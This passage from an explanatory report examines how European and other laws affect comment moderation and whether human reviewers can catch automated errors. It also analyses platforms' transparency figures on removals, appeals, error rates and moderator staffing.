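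The judgment permits this kind of liability but does not oblige states to impose it. The Council of Europe's *Commercially run internet news portal was liable for offensive online comments* points out that the case also did not concern discussion forums or social media. The Grand Chamber assumed that prompt removal after publication would have been enough, but the media lawyer Dirk Voorhoof told the publishers' association WAN-IFRA that he read the ruling as requiring Delfi to prevent clearly unlawful comments from appearing. In practice the difference may be small, because a site can remove unreported comments quickly only if it checks all of them. Inforrm (2015), a blog on media law, concluded that the judgment left both internet users and the media with less freedom of expression.

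The comments in a second case, *Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016) (*MTE and Index.hu*), were much closer to borderline. Readers of two sites, one belonging to a news portal and the other to a self-regulatory body for internet companies, had posted vulgar comments about the misleading business practices of a real estate website. *ECtHR confirms and tempers Delfi judgment* (Voorhoof and Lievens, 2016) reports that both sites removed the comments as soon as they learned of the lawsuit. Hungary's highest court still found them liable for allowing the comments to be published.

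This time the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of freedom of expression. Media Defence's *European Court clarifies intermediary liability standard* explains that the court distinguished the case from Delfi's because Delfi's involved clearly unlawful speech, namely hate speech and incitement to violence. The joke about the mayor is much more like the Hungarian comments, though milder. A newspaper sued over it would therefore have a strong argument under the second judgment.

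### Why liability still favours removal

A strong legal defence may not reassure a publisher that wants to stay out of court. The two Hungarian sites won, but only after a dispute that had begun in 2010 (Voorhoof, 2016). A commenter is much less likely to sue over a deleted joke, so keeping a comment is riskier for the publisher than removing it.

In the earlier arithmetic, liability raises $M$, the weight of a missed violation, but not $W$, the weight of a wrongful removal. With $M = 10$, $W = 5$ and no reviewers, the site in the example removed comments with a probability of violation above one-third, which meant 250 wrongful removals a day. Suppose fear of lawsuits raises $M$ to 50. The threshold falls to 5/55, or about 0.09. Wrongful removals rise to 590 a day, while missed violations fall from 150 to 90. With enough reviewers, most of the extra removals would be unnecessary, so liability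 harms free expression most where a publisher cannot afford moderators.

Critics made a similar argument about Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which the EU's rules have since largely replaced. From 2018, it required large social networks to delete manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to decide less clear cases within a week. *Content Moderation and the Quest for Democratic Legitimacy* (Fichtner, 2022), a study of German press coverage, found that critics objected to the law's lopsided incentives. Networks risked fines of up to €50 million for systematically failing to delete unlawful posts, but apparently no penalty for deleting lawful ones. The study did not measure how much lawful speech the networks removed.

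Wagner, Kettemann and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping interpretations of the law in online content moderation in Germany*, compared the legal judgements of an unnamed, medium-sized German platform with their own and found considerable differences. By their reading, the platform removed legal content that it believed to be illegal, but also left illegal content up. Incentives to remove too much therefore do not guarantee that a site will remove the right content. Some of the differences may be reasonable disagreements between lawyers, since it is not always clear whether content is illegal.

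Article 16 of the Digital Services Act relieves some of this pressure, because a report gives a host legal knowledge of illegal content only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. If the mayor reports the joke as defamatory, his report alone is unlikely to meet that standard.

### Data protection and AI law

Two other European laws mention human involvement, but neither gives much protection to an ordinary comment. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have a legal effect on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Removing one joke is very unlikely to qualify, but permanently banning someone from an account they need for work might.

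Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it, and they must be aware of the danger of automation bias. However, comment moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring and credit scoring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed the high-risk duties, even for listed systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. A publisher could still use Article 14 as a checklist when buying moderation software.

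### The United Kingdom and the United States

British law treats newspaper comments more leniently than social media. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social platforms to deal with illegal content and to accept complaints, but it exempts services where users can only comment on the provider's own content, as in most newspapers' comment sections. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives websites a defence against claims over readers' posts. A website can lose this defence if it mishandles a complaint about a post whose author the claimant cannot identify, but not merely by moderating comments. The European Convention on Human Rights also applies in the UK, so British courts have to take the Delfi and Hungarian judgments into account.

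In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally prevents courts from treating a site as the publisher of its users' comments. It also protects sites that in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. Congress wrote the law partly so that sites could moderate without becoming liable for what they missed, although Fichtner describes the first protection as depending on a platform not engaging in an editorial process. An American newspaper therefore has less legal reason to remove a doubtful comment, and the commenter has no general federal right to an explanation or a human appeal.

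### The argument against relying on reviewers

Laws that call for human review assume that reviewers can catch the software's mistakes. Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

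Green's first objection is that people are bad at deciding when to overrule an algorithm, so they accept wrong recommendations and reject right ones. American judges, for example, often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. He also sees little value in a right to human review after the decision, because it puts the burden on people who have already suffered the harm and may not have the time or knowledge to complain.

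Green's second objection follows from the first. If officials believe that a person will catch the mistakes, they may adopt a system they would otherwise have rejected. When it fails, they can blame the person. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a faulty facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The same chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that responsibility lay mainly with those who had chosen to use the system.

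A publisher could likewise install software that misreads sarcasm, assure readers that people make the final decisions, and then blame a moderator when a harmless joke disappears. Green would shift attention from the reviewer to the institution. Under Green's proposal, a government agency would have to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and get public approval before using it. A newspaper would not need public approval for its comment filter, but it could test whether its moderators catch the filter's mistakes before it promises readers that they will.

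Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Moderators have an easier task in one respect, because they can read the comment they are judging. But Green's doubts apply more strongly to grey-area comments, because the experiment with emissions figures suggested that reviewers do worst when they have to interpret the rules.

### What a reviewer needs

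Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept that the evidence is mixed but warn against dismissing human oversight before deciding what would make it effective. They cite cases in which people caught automated errors, and define the aim of oversight as reducing risk. They consider a reviewer effective only if all four conditions in the table are met.

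Suppose a newspaper's moderator has to get through 900 comments in two hours, which gives her eight seconds for each. The joke about the mayor arrives with a recommendation to remove it:

| Condition | What it means | With eight seconds per comment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | She can keep the joke, but cannot rescue comments that never reach her |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to decide well | She can read the joke, but not the article about the buses |
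| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | Her attention may fade after hundreds of similar comments |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent harm and respects the interests of everyone affected | A speed target or her employer's fear of lawsuits may pull her the other way |

A moderator who has eight seconds per comment mainly lacks epistemic access, meaning enough understanding of the case to judge it. The Snapchat moderators took about 18 seconds per post, even though they judged single posts without a thread. Sterz and colleagues give a similar example, in which a person has only a few seconds to react to a system's warnings. Eight seconds would still be enough to spot a crude mistake by a word filter.

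The four conditions also help with Green's worry about blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three together amount to moral responsibility. If the newspaper gives its moderator no time to find out what the joke means, she is not morally responsible for misjudging it, but the people who set her workload may be. Sterz and colleagues warn that the law may define responsibility differently.

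Their definition deliberately leaves open how much knowledge or attention is enough, because different settings need different amounts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a more practical test, which is whether oversight makes harm, including harm the reviewers themselves cause, less likely or less severe. By that test, a moderator who restores ten good jokes but also approves ten threats may have made things worse, even if she formally met every condition.

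Some improvements concern reviewers' jobs more than the software. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws on job-design research to suggest that reviewers who find their work meaningful may be more likely to have intentions that fit their role. Sterz and colleagues note that accountability may make reviewers more attentive but can backfire if they must file a report only when they overrule the software.

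The most direct remedy is to give the moderator more time. If 90 of the 900 comments got a minute each and the rest still got eight seconds, the work would take 3 hours and 18 minutes instead of two hours, a 65% increase in staff time. The moderator would still have to recognise, within her first eight seconds on each comment, which 90 needed longer.

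## What companies report about errors, appeals and staff

How long a moderator can spend on a doubtful comment depends on how many moderators the company employs and how much of the work it automates. Large platforms publish figures on both, and on errors and appeals, partly because the Digital Services Act requires them to. These figures show how much a platform removes, but they are a less reliable guide to how often it is right, because companies count errors in different ways.

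### Removals and appeals on Facebook

Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the EU from January to June 2025 and groups removed posts and comments by the rule they broke. The hateful conduct category roughly matches what Rossini calls intolerance, and many personal insults presumably fall under bullying and harassment.

| | Hateful conduct | Bullying and harassment | All rules |
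| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removals | 923,388 | 1,355,744 | 23,800,120 |
| Removed by software | 49% | 15% | 81% |
| Appeals by authors | 197,216 | 312,166 | 2,253,559 |
| Restored after an appeal | 22,804 | 54,020 | 786,034 |
| Restored, as a share of appeals | 11.6% | 17.3% | 34.9% |
| Restored, as a share of removals | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.3% |

(The percentages are approximate, because some appeals and restorations concern posts that Facebook removed before January.)

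Software handled a much smaller share of the moderation of harassment than of hateful conduct. This makes sense because software can recognise a slur more easily than a remark that is hurtful only because of who wrote it and who received it.

Users won a larger share of their appeals under some rules that Facebook enforced mainly with software. For adult nudity, software made 94% of the removals, and Facebook restored 55% of the posts that users appealed. Perhaps the software made more mistakes, or perhaps its mistakes about nudity were easier to see than mistakes about insults, where a second person may find no clear reason to disagree with the first. Meta does not separate appeals against software from appeals against people's decisions, so its figures cannot show which explanation is right.

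Facebook and Instagram decided half of all authors' complaints within 0.9 hours. An appeal decided that quickly could restore a joke while people are still reading the thread, but difficult cases may take longer.

The figures on demotion, or showing a post to fewer people, are the closest data on borderline cases, because Meta notes that a demoted post has not necessarily broken a rule. Software made all but 26 of Facebook's 48,115 demotions for hateful conduct. Users complained about 9,516 demotions of their posts, and Facebook reversed 4,358 of those, or 46%, which is four times its reversal rate for removals.

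### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose Facebook removes 1,000 posts for hateful conduct, and authors appeal and win as often as in the table. They appeal 214 of the removals, and Facebook restores 25 posts. Nobody challenges the other 786 removals, and the appeals do not reveal how many of those were wrong:

| | If 1% of unchallenged removals were wrong | If 20% of unchallenged removals were wrong |
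| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful removals that Facebook reversed | 25 | 25 |
| Wrongful removals that nobody appealed | 8 | 157 |
| Error rate among all 1,000 removals | 3.3% | 18.2% |

The reversal rate among appeals is 11.6% in both columns. The example also assumes that Facebook decides every appeal correctly.

People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts are removed. Those who know they broke the rules may not appeal, in which case the reversal rate will overstate the error rate. But a reader whose joke about the mayor was removed may not think it worth the trouble of appealing either. People may be especially unlikely to appeal the removal of grey-area comments if they care less about them than about losing an account.

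Missed violations leave even less evidence, since the author of a hateful comment that stays up has nothing to appeal, though a person who reported it can complain. In the same six months, people made 1.94 million complaints about decisions on posts and comments they had reported, and Facebook then removed 190,252 items. Meta does not break these complaints down by rule, and they cover only content that somebody reported.

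### Different error rates for the same company

In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, Meta (2025) introduced "enforcement precision", the share of removals that were correct. It was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram worldwide. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), it had reached about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was still wrong.

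Meta also expresses the same mistakes as a share of everything people post, which gives less than 0.1%. Even a rate this low can mean many mistakes, because people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If Meta wrongly removed 0.05% of 200 billion items, it would make 100 million mistakes. Enforcement precision is more relevant to a commenter whose joke was removed.

A third measure, the automation overturn rate, is the share of automated actions that Meta later reversed. In the EU, it was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined in the first half of 2025. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, because it restores some posts that did break the rules and never restores some that it removed wrongly.

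The 4.1% also seems to understate reversals of posts and comments. Meta gives separate rates for Facebook content in 24 languages, and every one is higher, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with German at 18.5% and English at 10.7%. This is probably because the combined figure includes accounts. Facebook's software closed 105 million accounts in those six months and removed 19 million posts and comments, so closures of fake accounts, which are rarely reversed, could pull the average down.

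TikTok's figures are also hard to reconcile. Social Media Today reports that, in the EU in the second half of 2025, TikTok said checks, possibly by people, had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. Yet TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed worldwide in the last quarter of that year, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. That is 4.8%, twice the implied error rate. The two figures cover different regions and kinds of content, and the worldwide one includes removals by people.

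TikTok (2025) reported about 27.8 million removals in the EU for the first half of 2025. For the second half it reported 112 million, but it had also expanded its reporting on comments, as Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes, so the fourfold increase does not necessarily mean that its moderation became that much stricter.

### Accuracy depends on what the company tests

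The European Commission gave platforms a common template to make such figures comparable, and the platforms published their first reports in this format in February 2026. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined eight platforms' reports for July to December 2025 in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

Platforms had to give the accuracy, precision (the share of flagged items that broke the rules) and recall (the share of violations caught) of their automated systems. Together, these three measures imply how common violations were among the items the company tested:

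| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 1% or less |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | About 96% |
| X | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | About 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | About 1% |

The last column assumes that each company calculated its three measures from the same items. For every 100 violations, TikTok's software missed about 6.2 and wrongly flagged about 2.3 permitted items, making 8.5 mistakes. Its accuracy implies 8.2 mistakes per 100 items tested, so about 96 of those 100 must have been violations. Facebook's figures imply that almost all of its test items were permitted. In such a test, software could miss nearly half of the violations and still have an accuracy that rounds to 100%.

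TikTok reported a recall of 0.938, which matches the 93.8% of violating content that it said its software acted on without human review. The company therefore seems to have counted only violations that software or people had already found. A coded insult that nobody noticed would not lower TikTok's recall, whereas Facebook's 0.52 may include violations that its normal moderation had missed.

YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% is barely credible. The company reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, excluding ads. If all of them were automated, that recall would imply 20 billion violations in the EU in six months. A reporting mistake or an unusual definition is more likely. Snapchat reported a precision of 0.94, a recall of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.84. These figures can't all describe the same set of items, because that precision and recall would give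 an accuracy of at least about 0.89.

### The EU database of decisions

Platforms must also send the EU a record of each decision to restrict content, with the reason for it. The eight platforms sent 630 million records in the second half of 2025. Trujillo and colleagues compared these with the platforms' own reports, counting actions that each platform took on its own initiative under its own rules:

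| | In the EU database | In the company's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | None | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |

X has sent the database only decisions about illegal content, so its ordinary removals of insults are missing altogether.

The database is also an unreliable source on human review. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no record in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all its records as involving no automation, even though it acted on most of the content the day it was created, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

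Even a perfect record would omit the text of the comment, so researchers can use the database to count decisions but not to assess whether they were correct. An entry from May 2026, the European Commission's *Statement of reason details* (2026), concerns content that TikTok removed for harassment and bullying after someone reported it. The explanation repeats TikTok's general policy of welcoming different viewpoints "but not toxicity or trolling". Nobody outside the company could tell from this whether the content was a threat or a joke.

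### Disputes outside the company

Independent dispute bodies see the content when the platform sends it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. In 7,378 of them, the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Only the other 2,907 decisions are evidence about moderation, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 59% of those.

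| Decision under dispute | Cases reviewed | Centre disagreed with the platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| Removed as harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| Left up after a report of hate speech | 1,433 | 70% |
| Left up after a report of harassment or bullying | 79 | 37% |

The sample is too unusual to show that platforms systematically fail to enforce their hate speech rules, although *Racist comments, antisemitic videos, AI deepfakes* (Davies, 2026) presented the results as evidence of this. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or promote better reporting on minorities supplied more than 1,000 of the cases about content left up, and presumably chose strong ones. The centre disagreed with the platform in 68% of their cases. It disagreed in a little under 60% of the other cases about content left up, but the users who brought those cases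 had also chosen which decisions to dispute.

The cases still show that company appeal figures can hide one kind of error, the failure to remove hate speech. One of the three organisations, digiQ, submitted mostly Slovak hate speech that filters had missed or platforms had never assessed, and the centre disagreed with the platforms in 84% of its cases. Facebook's automation overturn rate for Slovak was only 9.8%, lower than for English. That rate covers only what the software removed, so it can be low even when the software misses a lot of hate speech.

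The lower figure for harassment may reflect uncertainty about where an insult becomes bullying. With only 79 cases, it may also reflect who complained. When the centre disagrees with a platform about a borderline comment, the platform has not necessarily made a mistake.

Winning a dispute often changes little. The centre took 65 days on average, and it knew of only a handful of cases in which platforms had carried out its decisions on the three organisations' complaints. YouTube maintains that comments fall outside the Digital Services Act, which would leave its commenters without this remedy.

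Facebook and Instagram users may be able to appeal to the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's decisions and recommends changes. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, Meta (2026) says it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing" 80% of the 326 recommendations it has answered. Because this percentage includes changes Meta has committed only to explore, it does not show how much the Board has altered Meta's use of automation.

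### Fewer removals and fewer moderators

Meta was removing less content during part of the period when its mistakes fell. In early 2025, after it relaxed its policies, the company reported half as many mistakes, but bullying and harassment rose on Facebook, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The campaign group Digitalt Ansvar found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025, according to the Danish Ministry of Higher Education and Science's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*. These changes fit the usual trade-off, in which removing less content leads to fewer wrongful removals but more missed violations.

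Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* describes an outside count of abusive comments aimed at lawmakers. After Meta scaled back its proactive enforcement, hateful comments rose from 6,900 to more than 30,000, and bullying comments from 15,700 to 39,900. Angrier politics or more comments overall could explain part of the increase, but enforcement precision does not measure this kind of change.

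The companies' plans for staff are less definite than their changes to software:

| | Announced or under test | Already done |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | Less human review over the next few years, with fewer outside contractors | Began deploying more advanced AI by March 2026 |
| TikTok | A pilot of language models in moderation in 2025 | Cut its EU moderators from 6,354 to 5,807 by December 2024 |

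Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth* gives the TikTok staff figures and suggests that greater reliance on AI may explain the 9% fall. The fall came before the pilot reported in TikTok's *Q3 2025 Quarterly Safety Report*, so it is weak evidence that language models replaced those moderators.

Meta says people will concentrate on the "most sensitive and difficult areas of enforcement". It supported the plan with a test in which language models beat its existing software and reviewers at detecting accounts that impersonate celebrities. That task has a right answer, so success at it is little evidence of how well the models judge sarcasm. The Meta employees who told the Guardian that its systems struggle with nuance were worried about harder cases than impersonation.

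It is unclear whether a grey-area insult would count as sensitive or difficult. Facebook already chooses content for human review by its severity, how fast it is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. A mild joke about a mayor, with 40 readers and a low score for likely rule-breaking, would rank near the bottom on all three.

### Figures that would test human review

To find out whether reviewers handle grey-area comments well, outsiders would need figures on those comments alone. The hateful-conduct page of Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* lists how common violations are, how many items Meta acted on, how many it found before a report, and how many people appealed or Meta restored. Together with the EU report, it offers only partial substitutes for the figures that matter:

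| Figure needed | Closest figure from Meta |
| --- | --- |
| How often two reviewers disagree about the same doubtful comment | None |
| How often reviewers correct the software, and whether they are right | Reversals on appeal, with software and human decisions combined |
| How many violations remain among comments that no person checked | Estimates of how common violations are, for a whole category |
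| What happens to doubtful comments | Demotions, and complaints about them |

Meta probably has the data to do better, since it says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by both its software and its reviewers. But the results of such checks depend on who does them. In late 2025 the company said an apparent rise in bullying on Facebook was largely due to changes in reviewers' training and working methods that affected how they labelled the samples. Meta has since begun using AI to help measure how common violations are. If similar models moderate comments and check the results, both may miss the same sarcastic insults.

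Having two reviewers independently judge a few hundred demoted posts would be more informative. If they agreed on only 60%, an error rate for those posts would depend mainly on which reviewer Meta asked.
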